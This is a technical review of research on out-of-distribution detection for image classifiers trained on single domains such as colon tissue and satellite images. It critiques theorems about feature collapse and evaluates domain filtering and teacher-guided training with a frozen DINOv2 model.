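The theorem is less trivial if the domain features vary within the training set, as the two shades of stain do. A fully compressed network would then ignore the shade, at least over the range of shades in its training images, but it might not ignore the absence of any stain.

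The label blindness theorem had the same gap. A network that uses only cell shapes can have the same loss on the training images as one that also outputs a special value for anything unstained, but the second network rejects every digit because digits are unstained.

Predicting failure on digits requires assuming that the network still ignores domain features when they take values absent from its training data, and that the digit's remaining properties resemble those of some tissue. Even a network that uses only cell shapes might produce an unusual feature for an image that contains no cells.

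When Yang and colleagues write that pretrained features have $I(x_d; z) > 0$, they must mean information over a wider collection of images, such as tissue mixed with digits. The claim makes sense there because the domain label varies across the mixture. But the supervised network minimised its loss on tissue alone, so the theorem does not apply to the mixture.

Both assumptions could still hold in practice. Weight decay can push a network to drop responses it doesn't use. But a ResNet initialised with ImageNet weights already responds to many things besides tissue, and training on tissue labels does not directly penalise an unusual response to a digit. Only experiments can show which effect is stronger.

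### Eleven datasets and three kinds of training

Yang and colleagues collected eleven single-domain datasets into a benchmark called Domain Bench. Colon and Tissue contain microscope images of colon and kidney tissue, EuroSAT contains satellite images of ten kinds of land use, and FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. The other seven show butterflies, playing cards, dishes (Food-101), waste, plant leaves, rocks and yoga poses. The yoga dataset has the fewest classes, with six, and Food-101 has the most, with 101.

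A random third of each dataset's classes was withheld as in-domain OOD, and the experiment was repeated with five different selections. The out-of-domain images came from eight other datasets: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, Places365 (scenes), a set of textures, and a set of chest X-rays.

They trained three networks on each selection. The first was a ResNet-50 initialized with ImageNet weights and trained for 300 epochs with cross-entropy. The second was a small DINOv2 transformer, fine-tuned for 75 epochs with the same loss. The third was a ResNet-50 initialized with random weights and trained for 500 epochs with the supervised contrastive loss. In each case they kept the weights with the best validation accuracy, which may come from before the end of training. They did not report NC1, so it is unclear how far the features had collapsed.

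The averages below leave out the Rock dataset. Each cell gives the FPR@95 in percent on unseen classes, then on other domains. OOD is the positive class, so the FPR is the percentage of familiar images wrongly flagged as OOD. ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing the energy.

| Score | ResNet-50 | Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Supervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 61.8 / 38.9 | 65.4 / 43.0 | – |
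| Energy | 65.3 / 41.4 | 65.0 / 37.3 | – |
| ReAct | 71.9 / 47.7 | 64.2 / 36.4 | – |
| NCI | 74.5 / 36.1 | 66.7 / 35.3 | – |
| Nearest neighbour | 64.4 / 25.8 | 61.9 / 25.4 | 61.5 / 32.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9 / 16.2 | 62.5 / 18.5 | 62.3 / 34.7 |

The nearest-neighbour score on a frozen DINOv2, with no training on any of these datasets, gave 79.7% on unseen classes and 0.9% on other domains.

The supervised networks lost at most part of their domain information. Their average false-alarm rates on other domains run from 16.2% to 47.7%, whereas a total loss would reduce them to guessing, with rates near 95%. In every cell, they also detected other domains better than unseen classes. The loss still matters in practice, because a detector with a false-alarm rate of 16% would be of little use to a hospital, and the frozen DINOv2's results show that the task is easy.

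On some datasets the order reverses. The ResNet trained on EuroSAT had a softmax rate of 41.3% on unseen kinds of land use and 49.8% on other domains, so a new type of satellite image was easier to detect than a digit or a photograph of a room. Yang and colleagues take such cases as confirmation of their theory. With the Mahalanobis distance, however, the same network's rates were 51.4% on unseen land use and 13.7% on other domains.

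Yang and colleagues also did not train the same networks on varied photographs under the same conditions, so the benchmark results do not show that the single domain causes the failure. Networks trained on varied photographs can fail on digits too. The WideResNet that Peng and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 had a nearest-neighbour FPR@95 of 31.3% on MNIST, compared with 26.7% for the ResNet trained on colon tissue.

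### The colon classifier in detail

For the ResNet trained on colon tissue, Yang and colleagues report every foreign dataset separately. These are the FPR@95 values in percent:

| OOD images | Softmax | Energy | ReAct | NCI | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen tissue | 59.1 | 61.0 | 39.0 | 74.5 | 40.0 | 40.8 |
| Chest X-rays | 3.3 | 3.1 | 41.0 | 11.0 | 12.4 | 16.7 |
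| MNIST | 38.2 | 41.1 | 45.7 | 14.4 | 26.7 | 27.7 |
| SVHN | 63.5 | 77.4 | 77.2 | 42.4 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.8 | 89.1 | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.9 | 8.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.9 | 92.1 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 11.6 | 9.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 72.4 | 89.3 | 72.3 | 24.4 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Places365 | 36.9 | 75.5 | 52.4 | 29.2 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Textures | 96.1 | 98.5 | 74.2 | 28.5 | 17.8 | 13.2 |

The softmax rates for the eight foreign datasets average 53.0%, the figure that the abstract gives for MNIST alone.

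ReAct had a rate of 41.0% on the chest X-rays, which Yang and colleagues cite to argue that collapse affects nearby domains, the ones most likely to reach a pathology classifier by mistake. With the same network, softmax had a rate of 3.3% and energy had 3.1%, so the features had not lost the difference between tissue and X-rays. ReAct differs from energy only in cutting off large activations, so that step accounts for the failure.

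Textures show the opposite pattern. Softmax and energy did slightly worse than guessing, while the Mahalanobis distance had a rate of 13.2%. The classifier's last layer assigned logits to textures that were as high as those for real tissue, even though the texture features lay some distance from the tissue features.

On each of the eight foreign datasets, at least one score had a rate below 16%. Choosing the best score for each dataset is not a usable detection method, because nobody could know in advance which score to choose. But these low rates do show that the features of this supposedly collapsed network differ between tissue and every foreign domain. The gap between these best rates and the frozen DINOv2's, which were all 0.0% or 0.1%, still needs to be explained.

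### What poor detection says about information

Yang and colleagues interpret their results as lower bounds on domain information. Suppose half of a test set is tissue and half comes from another domain, so that the domain label $d$ has an entropy of one bit. If a detector has an overall error rate of $e$, Fano's inequality gives

$$I(d; z) \ge 1 - H_b(e)$$

where $H_b$ is the entropy of an event with probability $e$. The bound can be worked out for the colon classifier and CIFAR-100. At the threshold for FPR@95, the detector misses 5% of the photographs. With energy, it also raises a false alarm on 92.1% of the tissue, so the error rate is 48.6% and the bound is 0.0006 bits. With the Mahalanobis distance, the false-alarm rate is 9.0%, the error rate is 7.0%, and the bound is 0.63 bits.

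Both scores use the same features, so those features hold at least 0.63 bits of information whichever score is used. Someone who had tried only the energy score might have concluded that they held almost none. For the frozen DINOv2, with no false alarms, the bound is 0.83 bits, the highest value possible at this threshold because the detector still misses 5% of the photographs.

A low lower bound does not rule out a high true value. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not measure $I(x_d; z)$ or prove that it is zero, and that a detector might make poor use of information the features contain. Their comparison therefore shows that DINOv2 features contain a lot of domain information, but not that supervised features contain little.

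One could test whether the frozen features have lost domain information by training a flexible classifier on them to separate tissue from photographs. If the classifier failed on new images, that would be much stronger evidence of loss than a poor OOD score. Its success would not solve the detection problem, because the classifier, like a linear probe for hidden subclasses, would be trained on labelled examples, in this case from both domains. The test would show whether poor detection comes from lost information or an unsuitable score.

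### Filtering with a frozen model

The frozen DINOv2 is excellent on other domains and poor on unseen classes, while the supervised networks are better on unseen classes. Yang and colleagues combine the two in a procedure that they call domain filtering:

1. Compute the frozen DINOv2 features of all the training images.
2. For each training image, find the distance to its 50th-nearest neighbour, and set a threshold that 99% of these distances do not exceed.
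3. Reject a new image as OOD if its own distance to the 50th-nearest training image is above the threshold.
4. Pass every other image to an ordinary OOD score computed from the supervised network.

The method never combines the two models' scores, so a bad score from one doesn't offset a good score from the other, as can happen when a detector averages them. It requires a second network at test time, along with the stored DINOv2 features of the training set.

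With the nearest-neighbour score as the final step, the filter lowered the ResNet's average rate on other domains from 25.8% to 2.5%. The rate on unseen classes hardly changed, from 64.4% to 64.3%. The rate on other domains improved for all five selections of withheld classes on each dataset.

This result is good evidence that the filter works. Yang and colleagues also call it strong evidence for their theory, but DINOv2's success does not show why the ResNet failed, because the two models differ in architecture, training data, use of labels and input image size. The filter would help just as much if the supervised features contained plenty of domain information that the usual scores did not detect.

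The Mahalanobis results don't fit the published procedure. If the filter rejects nearly all the foreign images, the choice of score in the last step should hardly affect the rate on other domains. With ReAct the rate after filtering was 4.1%, as expected, but with the Mahalanobis distance the ResNet's rate fell only from 16.2% to 11.8%. On colon tissue, the filter cut the Mahalanobis rate for each of the eight foreign datasets by a little under half, for example from 27.7% to 15.5% on digits. A filter that rejected the digits would have brought this close to 1%. The code that produced these numbers probably combined the two stages differently from the published procedure, so the Mahalanobis results may understate what the filter can do.

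Yang and colleagues included the chest X-rays to answer another objection, that DINOv2's pretraining data may have included the foreign images or similar ones. They consider both X-rays and colon slides to be new to DINOv2, and it separated the two with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, although X-rays and colon slides look so different that almost any general-purpose feature might distinguish them.

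### The Rock dataset

The filter failed on Rock, a collection of about 2,000 photographs of seven kinds of rock. It lowered the ResNet's nearest-neighbour rate on other domains only from 61.8% to 52.5%. Including Rock would raise the filter's average over all the datasets from 2.5% to about 7%.

Some of the Rock photographs are close-ups of a rock's surface, and others show whole formations outdoors. One picture in the marble class appears to be a kitchen countertop. Such outliers are far from the other training images, and they raise the filter's threshold because it has to accept 99% of the training set. The threshold was about 1.78 for Rock, 1.08 for Food and 0.47 for Colon. If these are squared distances between features of length one, they correspond to cosines of 0.11, 0.46 and 0.77. An image could then pass even if its feature vector were almost at right angles to that of its 50th-nearest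 rock photograph.

The dataset's small size could also contribute, since 50 neighbours are a noticeable share of 2,000 images. But the filter worked well on the butterfly dataset, with a rate of 0.5%, even though that dataset is also small. It has only about 2,800 images in 75 classes, so an image's 50th neighbour usually belongs to another species.

Lowering the share of training images that the filter must accept from 99% to 98% cut the rate on Rock from 52.5% to 27.9%. Raising the share to 99.9% increased the rate to 60.1%. On the other ten datasets, the average rate was 2.2% at 98%, 2.5% at 99% and 7.7% at 99.9%.

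The frozen DINOv2 on its own had a rate of only 6.6% on Rock, meaning that to catch 95% of the foreign images, the filter would have had to reject about 7% of the familiar ones. Its features therefore separated most rock photographs from other domains, but the fixed threshold was in the wrong place. Yang and colleagues suggest that a dataset with such a high threshold may not be a single domain. That is reasonable, but reclassifying exceptions afterwards makes a theory harder to test, and someone building a classifier for rocks would still want it to reject digits.

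### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

The best evidence that supervised training on a narrow dataset does damage comes from DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning. The architecture, the starting weights and the score stay the same, and only the training on labels differs. These are the nearest-neighbour rates, in percent, for the nine datasets with the clearest figures:

| Dataset | Unseen classes, frozen | Unseen classes, fine-tuned | Other domains, frozen | Other domains, fine-tuned |
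|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 67.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Fashion | 65.6 | 68.5 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| Cards | 91.9 | 69.7 | 2.9 | 21.7 |
| EuroSAT | 69.1 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 23.4 |
| Garbage | 87.2 | 79.2 | 0.4 | 45.8 |
| Food | 80.0 | 70.8 | 0.6 | 48.4 |
| Butterfly | 93.0 | 77.6 | 0.0 | 48.7 |
| Yoga | 83.7 | 79.2 | 1.7 | 51.2 |
| Rock | 91.9 | 90.0 | 6.6 | 72.1 |

Fine-tuning made other domains harder to detect on every dataset, often by more than 40 points, and made unseen classes easier to detect on all but one. Training on labels evidently made the network better at distinguishing classes within the domain but less sensitive to everything else.

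Colon tissue lost almost nothing, although the theory suggests that a dataset from a single instrument should suffer most because its domain features are the most uniform. With the Mahalanobis distance, the rate for colon tissue after fine-tuning was just 0.3%. The largest losses came instead from photographs of food, butterflies, yoga poses and rocks, which vary much more in background and lighting. These photographs also look more like the foreign test images, which are mostly photographs, so a modest loss of sensitivity could cause many errors on food and very few on tissue.

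Fine-tuning can harm a good pretrained representation even when the new dataset is not limited to a single domain. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fine-tuned DINOv2 on the thousand classes of ImageNet, which has almost no domain features under Yang and colleagues' definition. Before fine-tuning, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR@95 of 29.3% across four OOD datasets, far better than the 54.2% of the best model trained on images and captions. After fine-tuning, detection got worse on three of the four. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fitting boundaries between so many classes with limited data.

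### Supervised contrastive training

Yang and colleagues included the supervised contrastive network to test whether a different training objective would preserve domain features. It did worse than the cross-entropy network on other domains, with average rates of 34.7% against 16.2% with the Mahalanobis distance and 32.9% against 25.8% with the nearest-neighbour score. On unseen classes, the two kinds of ResNet were within three points of each other.

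This is not surprising, since the supervised contrastive loss also uses only the class labels and rewards exact collapse. But the two networks differed in more than their loss. The contrastive network started from random weights, while the cross-entropy network started from ImageNet weights. The contrastive network also trained on images with altered colours, some turned grey, which makes a network rely less on colour, and colour may be one of the best clues to the domain in stained tissue.

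Yang and colleagues compared the two losses again in a 2026 follow-up on eight of the datasets, this time including Rock. On other domains, contrastive training again gave higher (worse) rates than the other loss, at 32.0% against 25.6% with the Mahalanobis distance and 44.4% against 35.0% with the nearest-neighbour score. On unseen classes, its rate was higher with the Mahalanobis distance, at 80.8% against 70.1%, but lower with the nearest-neighbour score, at 64.7% against 70.3%. Because the same group used much the same data, this is more a check on the earlier result than an independent replication.

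### Medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* offers an independent test on three medical classifiers, all fine-tuned from pretrained weights with cross-entropy. One sorts small crops of stained tissue into dividing cells, lookalikes and background. Another identifies surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and the third distinguishes brain scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. The far-OOD images for the tissue classifier show cells prepared with other stains. For the surgical classifier they show bowel polyps and eye surgery, and for the brain classifier they are scans of hearts and abdomens. The AUROC on these images, in percent, was:

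| Score | Tissue | Surgery | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 80.9 | 32.5 | 78.5 |
| Energy | 84.5 | 34.3 | 69.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.2 | 37.8 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 90.9 | 51.5 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

The tissue and brain classifiers show results similar to the colon classifier's. Scores based on probabilities or logits are mediocre, while scores based on distances between features do well and separate the domains perfectly on brain scans. Across the benchmark's 24 detectors, feature-based scores tended to do better on medical images and logit-based scores on ImageNet. A possible explanation, according to the benchmark's paper, is that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which may produce more cohesive clusters of features.

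The surgical classifier comes closer to the failure that Yang and colleagues describe. Several scores were well below chance, so the network assigned higher confidence to images of polyps and eye operations than to images of its own kind of surgery. Part of the reason may be that it assigned many polyp images to its "no instrument" class with high confidence, which is arguably correct for a picture of a bowel without instruments.

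The classifier also made more obvious mistakes on surgical images closer to those it was trained on. It labelled many frames of robotic instruments from operations on pigs "grasper", with an average probability of 94.0%, compared with 79.1% for the familiar frames it gave that label. The mislabelled frames' features clustered near those of real graspers.

The last row of the table uses distances at every layer of the network. Its near-perfect results show that the surgical network did respond to the difference between domains, at least in its earlier layers, even though scores from the last layer did not reveal it. The method has the advantage of learning how to weight the layers from validation data that includes OOD examples. The benchmark paper calls the method's results potentially misleading because it mostly reacts to differences in scanners, stains and colours. Its performance dropped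 sharply when only the type of cell changed and the scanner and laboratory stayed the same. However, a detector needs this sensitivity to stains and colours to recognise a foreign domain.

### Satellite images

In *OpenEarthSensing*, Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on about 32,000 satellite images from 94 classes. They tested it on 95 unseen satellite classes and on SUN, a set of ordinary scene photographs. The maximum softmax probability and the largest logit were among the better scores for both kinds of OOD image, of the many they applied to the network. The softmax score also beat most methods that required extra training.

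On EuroSAT, by contrast, softmax was far worse than the Mahalanobis distance at detecting other domains. The difference may come from the data. EuroSAT has ten kinds of land use, while the larger benchmark has 94 classes ranging from whole landscapes to single objects, so a network trained on it has to keep many more properties of an image. Logit-based scores can still be the right choice for a network trained only on satellite images.

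Xiang and colleagues also tested familiar classes in images from other sources, such as drones and infrared sensors. Detection performance fell by 20% to 40% on average, because the detectors often flagged these familiar classes as OOD. These errors are only indirect evidence that domain features survive. A network that had lost all domain information would not make them just because the source changed, but the change may also have made the classes harder to recognise.

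### Frozen models for unseen classes

Frozen features avoid whatever damage training on narrow labels causes, but their main weakness is unseen classes, where DINOv2's rate was 79.7%. Larger models might reduce this weakness. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) found that detection from frozen features improved in both language and vision as the pretrained representations got better. The gap between a detector based on local distances and one based on the overall distribution also disappeared, so the choice of score may matter less for large frozen models than it did for the colon classifier.

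Pretraining on the relevant domain is another option. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) used frozen models pretrained on pathology images and their written descriptions. For each familiar diagnosis, they averaged the feature of one example slide with the feature of the diagnosis's name. They then scored each new slide by its highest cosine similarity to these averages. They also point out that earlier pathology studies mostly tested easy cases, such as healthy colon tissue shown to a model of prostate cancer.

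Kahya and colleagues' detector, which used frozen features and text, beat 40 others on more than 14,700 slides, including rare diseases and cancers close to the familiar ones. The other detectors used the same frozen features but first trained a small ResNet on the familiar diagnoses. Because their detector both skipped that training and added text, the comparison doesn't show how much each change helped. The pretraining data may also have included the supposedly unfamiliar diseases, with descriptions that could have named them.

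## Restoring lost directions with a pretrained teacher

Domain filtering needs a second network whenever the detector runs. Yang and colleagues (2026) use a frozen DINOv2 only during training, to train a classifier to keep responding to properties that the labels don't require. They also explain the failure geometrically, arguing that supervised training on a single domain leaves features that vary in so few directions that those of an image from another domain cannot lie far from those of familiar images. They call this domain-sensitivity collapse and treat neural collapse as its extreme case.

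The teacher improves detection on average, but the geometric account fits the results less well. Some of the most collapsed networks detect other domains easily, and one of the least collapsed fails badly.

### Effective rank and within-class share

Effective rank measures roughly how many directions the features vary in. Let $\hat\lambda_i$ be the share of the total variance that lies along the $i$-th principal direction. Then

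$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i\Big)$$

If five directions share the variance equally, the effective rank is 5. If one direction has 90% of the variance and another has 10%, it is 1.38. In a fully collapsed network with $C$ equally large classes, the features vary equally in $C-1$ directions, so the effective rank is $C-1$. A ResNet-50 that Yang and colleagues trained on six types of colon tissue had an effective rank of 5.2 in a space of 2,048 dimensions, very close to the fully collapsed value of 5.

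Their second measure is the share of the variance that lies within classes:

$$\rho_{\text{within}} = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_T)}$$

This share is 0.1 for the earlier example, where one class has features at 1 and 3 and the other has features at 7 and 9. It was 0.009 for the colon classifier, and it is zero under full collapse.

Features can have a low effective rank and still vary in every direction. Suppose five directions hold 99% of the variance, the remaining 2,043 hold the last 1%, and each group shares its part equally. The effective rank is then only 5.6.

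The two measures can also disagree. A network trained on four yoga poses had an effective rank of 4.5, which Yang and colleagues count as severe collapse, but 65% of the variance in its features was within classes. Images of the same pose still had very different features, though they differed in only a few directions.

### A linear example

To explain why training removes directions, Yang and colleagues use a model with two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Each input is $x = y\,a + s$, where $a$ is the direction that separates the classes and $s$ is variation unrelated to the class. The network computes a feature $z = Ax$ and classifies it with weights $w$. Training minimises

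$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top A x}\right)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert w\rVert^2 + \lVert A\rVert^2\right)$$

Suppose the first coordinate of the input separates the classes and the second describes the stain. Any nonzero weight on the second coordinate increases the penalty without helping to predict the class, so the best weight is zero. If $A = (3, 0)$, the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 50)$ both have the feature 3, so any score computed from that feature is the same for both.

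This conclusion holds only if the variation along $a$ is independent of the variation in other directions, an assumption the paper does not state. Suppose instead that the same random number $n$ is added to both coordinates, making the input $(y + n,\ n)$. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers the class exactly, so the best network uses both. Similarly, a tissue classifier might need to use the stain's overall darkness to judge whether a cell nucleus is unusually dark. It would then keep a domain feature because that feature helps it interpret the others.

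### The distance theorem

The main theorem concerns the nearest-neighbour score. Let $P$ project a feature onto the $k$ directions of greatest variance, with $k$ about $C-1$, and let $P_\perp$ give the remainder. Yang and colleagues call the span of these $k$ directions the class subspace, although they choose the directions by variance rather than by labels.

They assume that familiar and OOD images look alike within the class subspace, with any difference bounded by $\varepsilon$. They also assume that features have little outside it:

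$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P_\perp z\rVert^2 \le \tau^2$$

The paper introduces this second condition for familiar images, but the proof needs it for OOD images too. The theorem then states that

$$W_1\big(S_{\text{kNN}}(\text{ID}),\ S_{\text{kNN}}(\text{OOD})\big) \le \varepsilon + 4\tau^2$$

Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average shift needed to make one group's scores match the other's. The proof works because ignoring the directions outside the class subspace changes distances only slightly, and the two groups look alike within that subspace.

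The bound is wrong as stated, because $4\tau^2$ comes from a lemma about squared distances and the score is an ordinary distance. If every familiar image lies exactly on its class mean, and every OOD image lies 0.1 from a class mean at right angles to the class subspace, then $\varepsilon$ is 0 and $\tau^2$ is 0.01. The theorem then implies that the scores differ by at most 0.04, but they actually differ by 0.1. Replacing $\tau^2$ with a multiple of $\tau$ would fix the bound.

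Even if the bound were correct, detection could still be good. In the same example, all familiar images have a distance of 0 and all OOD images a distance of 0.1, so the AUROC is 100%. Dividing every feature by a thousand would make the Wasserstein distance a thousand times smaller without changing the AUROC. Detection depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of the familiar scores, and the theorem does not include that spread.

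The Mahalanobis distance magnifies directions in which familiar features hardly vary, which should let it avoid the problem. Yang and colleagues argue that practical versions limit this magnification by adding a constant $\lambda$ to each variance. The effect depends on the size of $\lambda$. Suppose the familiar variance in some direction is $10^{-6}$ and an OOD image is displaced by 0.01. With $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, that direction contributes about 0.09 to the squared distance of a typical familiar image and 9.1 to that of the OOD image, a clear difference. With $\lambda = 10^{-2}$, the contributions are 0.0001 and 0.01, both negligible beside those of the other directions. In their experiments with ordinary training, the Mahalanobis distance had the lowest error on other domains of all eight scores, so it evidently used some of the signal.

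### Distances within a class

The argument that high-variance directions outweigh the others has the same weakness here as it had for the digits that Peng and colleagues studied. A familiar image's nearest neighbours mostly belong to its own class, so the variance in the other directions should be compared with the variance within classes, not the total variance.

The colon classifier had a within-class variance of 0.0067 and a total variance of 0.7765, so two random images of the same class are typically $\sqrt{2 \times 0.0067} = 0.116$ apart. If a photograph's features differ from a class mean only by a displacement of 0.2 in an unused direction, the square of that displacement, 0.04, is only 5% of the total variance. But the photograph's typical distance to images of that class is $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.0067} = 0.216$, nearly twice the typical distance between two images of the class.

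Collapse would harm this kind of detection only if the network's response to OOD images shrank at least as fast as the variation among familiar ones. Peng and colleagues assume the opposite in a theorem about their own detector, holding the gap $\Delta$ between the average familiar and OOD scores fixed while the familiar scores' standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks. With a threshold halfway across the gap, at most $4\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ of familiar images are wrongly flagged as OOD. This bound is 4% when $\sigma$ is a tenth of $\Delta$, and it goes to zero under full collapse. The proof does not bound the number of missed OOD images, whose scores could vary widely. The two theorems reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about OOD images, and collapse on the training set does not determine which assumption holds.

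Yang and colleagues measured how much of each feature lay outside the class subspace. They trained networks on eight datasets, with five selections of withheld classes for each. In 38 of the 40 ordinary networks, the average was higher for OOD images than for familiar ones. They had predicted this, but it is in tension with their claim that training suppresses these directions for both groups. Both averages could still be small enough to satisfy the theorem, but a suitably scaled score could detect a consistent difference between them. The paper does not report how much the two groups overlap, which determines how well such a score would work.

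Other work also finds useful signal in low-variance directions. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), a classifier using only the first nine principal components of a network's features reached 94.1% accuracy, while one using components 10 to 512 reached 20.5%. The later components were nearly useless for classification, but OOD inputs varied more along them than familiar inputs did. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) assumes that stronger collapse may make the directions outside the main subspace more informative.

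Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, found a similar pattern in medical images. They took features from a frozen vision transformer, trained a small autoencoder to reconstruct the features of familiar tissue, and examined the reconstruction errors. Over 90% of the variance in these errors lay in fewer than a third of the directions. For each direction, they divided the average squared error of OOD cell images by that of familiar ones. This ratio was 1.64 times larger in the low-variance directions than in the others. Rescaling the errors by their variance, instead of using their plain length, raised the AUROC on similar but unfamiliar tissue from 77.8% to 83.4%. The result shows that a direction can be valuable for detection while contributing little to the total variance. It doesn't test whether training on pathology labels weakens the signal, because the transformer had no such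 training.

### Training with the teacher

Yang and colleagues' teacher-guided training adds a second task to ordinary classification. A frozen DINOv2 model is the teacher, and the classifier is the student.

1. Compute the teacher's feature $u(x)$ for every training image, the mean $\mu_c$ of these features for each class, and the overall mean $\mu$.
2. Find the directions in which the teacher's class means differ. With the centred means $\mu_c - \mu$ as the columns of a matrix $U$, the projection onto these directions is $P_{\text{cls}} = U(U^\top U + \epsilon I)^{-1}U^\top$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable.
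3. Remove those directions from each teacher feature, which leaves the residual $u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (I - P_{\text{cls}})(u(x) - \mu)$.
4. Attach a small network $h$ to the student, and train it to predict this residual from the student's feature $z$.
5. After training, discard both the teacher and $h$, and apply any OOD score to the student's features.

The student and $h$ train together on the loss

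$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_T\,\mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\big(h(z),\, u_{\text{dom}}(x)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, and the weight $\lambda_T$ is 1 in the main experiments. The method needs no OOD images and adds no computation at test time.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the teacher's feature has three coordinates, for tissue type, stain shade and the presence of any stain. Images of one tissue have features $(1, \pm 0.3, 5)$ and images of another have $(-1, \pm 0.3, 5)$. The overall mean is $(0, 0, 5)$ and the class means differ only in the first coordinate, so the residual is $(0, \pm 0.3, 0)$. The student therefore has to encode the shade, which cross-entropy alone would let it ignore.

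The third coordinate has no effect, because subtracting the overall mean removes whatever all the training images share. The student therefore never directly learns to encode that its images are stained. It learns to encode properties that vary within a class, such as shade or texture, and detection improves if foreign images also have unusual values of those properties. This mechanism is plausible but less direct than copying the teacher's domain information.

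### Results with a ResNet-50

Yang and colleagues tested the method on eight of the eleven datasets in their earlier benchmark, leaving out butterflies, playing cards and plant leaves. The student was again a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights. These are the average FPR@95 values, in percent, with OOD as the positive class:

| Score | Other domains, ordinary | Other domains, with teacher | Unseen classes, ordinary | Unseen classes, with teacher |
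|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 51.31 | 42.18 | 73.01 | 66.72 |
| Energy | 52.69 | 41.73 | 73.92 | 67.48 |
| ReAct | 51.92 | 37.59 | 72.99 | 71.46 |
| Nearest neighbour | 34.98 | 22.71 | 70.28 | 68.39 |
| Mahalanobis | 25.55 | 13.94 | 70.12 | 59.07 |

Every score improved on both kinds of OOD image, as did ViM and NCI. The true gain with the Mahalanobis distance may be smaller than the table shows, because the paper's results for the individual datasets average to a fall from 22.5% to 15.6% on other domains and from 68.4% to 63.2% on unseen classes. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

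The frozen teacher alone, with a Mahalanobis distance, had an error of 1.09% on other domains and 81.21% on unseen classes. The student remained far behind its teacher on other domains but was well ahead of it on unseen classes. Yang and colleagues attribute the teacher's weakness on unseen classes to a lack of class information in its features. Its result on colon tissue is evidence against this. The error there was 100%, but the AUROC was 28.6%, well below chance, so the teacher's features did separate unseen tissue from familiar tissue. The Mahalanobis distance ranked the unseen tissue as more familiar.

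The effect of the teacher varied widely between datasets. Each cell below gives the value for ordinary training and then for training with the teacher. The last two columns are Mahalanobis FPR@95, in percent:

| Dataset | Effective rank | Accuracy (%) | Other domains | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 5.2 → 12.1 | 99.7 → 99.7 | 12.7 → 0.7 | 40.6 → 26.4 |
| EuroSAT | 8.1 → 15.9 | 99.3 → 99.2 | 13.7 → 1.8 | 51.4 → 43.5 |
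| Fashion | 6.2 → 18.0 | 98.4 → 98.3 | 6.3 → 2.7 | 75.5 → 64.4 |
| Tissue | 5.3 → 9.9 | 78.9 → 79.0 | 3.7 → 0.9 | 91.3 → 93.5 |
| Food | 65.3 → 117.1 | 52.9 → 57.8 | 52.2 → 35.2 | 76.8 → 74.4 |
| Rock | 307.9 → 389.3 | 66.5 → 74.2 | 46.5 → 33.9 | 83.5 → 83.9 |
| Yoga | 4.5 → 47.0 | 84.8 → 80.7 | 30.2 → 31.7 | 70.7 → 66.1 |
| Garbage | 79.0 → 64.9 | 90.0 → 92.4 | 14.5 → 17.9 | 57.5 → 53.2 |

Accuracy fell by 4.1 points on Yoga but rose by 1.4 points on average, so the additional task did not generally interfere with classification. The gains of 7.7 points on Rock and 4.8 on Food are large enough to suggest that the teacher supplied useful visual knowledge the student lacked.

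Yang and colleagues write that detection error falls in proportion to the gain in effective rank, and illustrate this with a chart of five datasets. Across all eight datasets, the correlation between the gain in rank and the fall in Mahalanobis error on other domains is 0.49, which is weak evidence with so few points. The clearest exception is Yoga, which the chart omits: its effective rank grew tenfold, but detection of other domains did not improve. The chart also omits Garbage, where rank fell and the error rose slightly. One bad selection of classes could account for that rise, because the error with the teacher varied widely between the five selections (a standard deviation of 34 points).

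Scores based on logits sometimes got much worse. On Fashion, the energy score's error on other domains rose from 15.8% to 53.7%, even though the Mahalanobis distance improved. The best weight for the teacher's loss also depends on the score. On EuroSAT, raising the weight from 0.5 to 2 lowered ReAct's error on other domains from 36.1% to 14.6%, while the Mahalanobis error was lowest, at 1.8%, with weights of 1 and 1.5. Someone without OOD images to test on would have no obvious way to choose the weight.

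### When the student starts as a copy of the teacher

The method helped much less when the student was itself a DINOv2 model. On other domains, the average Mahalanobis error fell only from 22.30% to 21.46%, and the nearest-neighbour error from 31.87% to 29.99%. On unseen classes, the Mahalanobis error fell from 68.30% to 64.17%.

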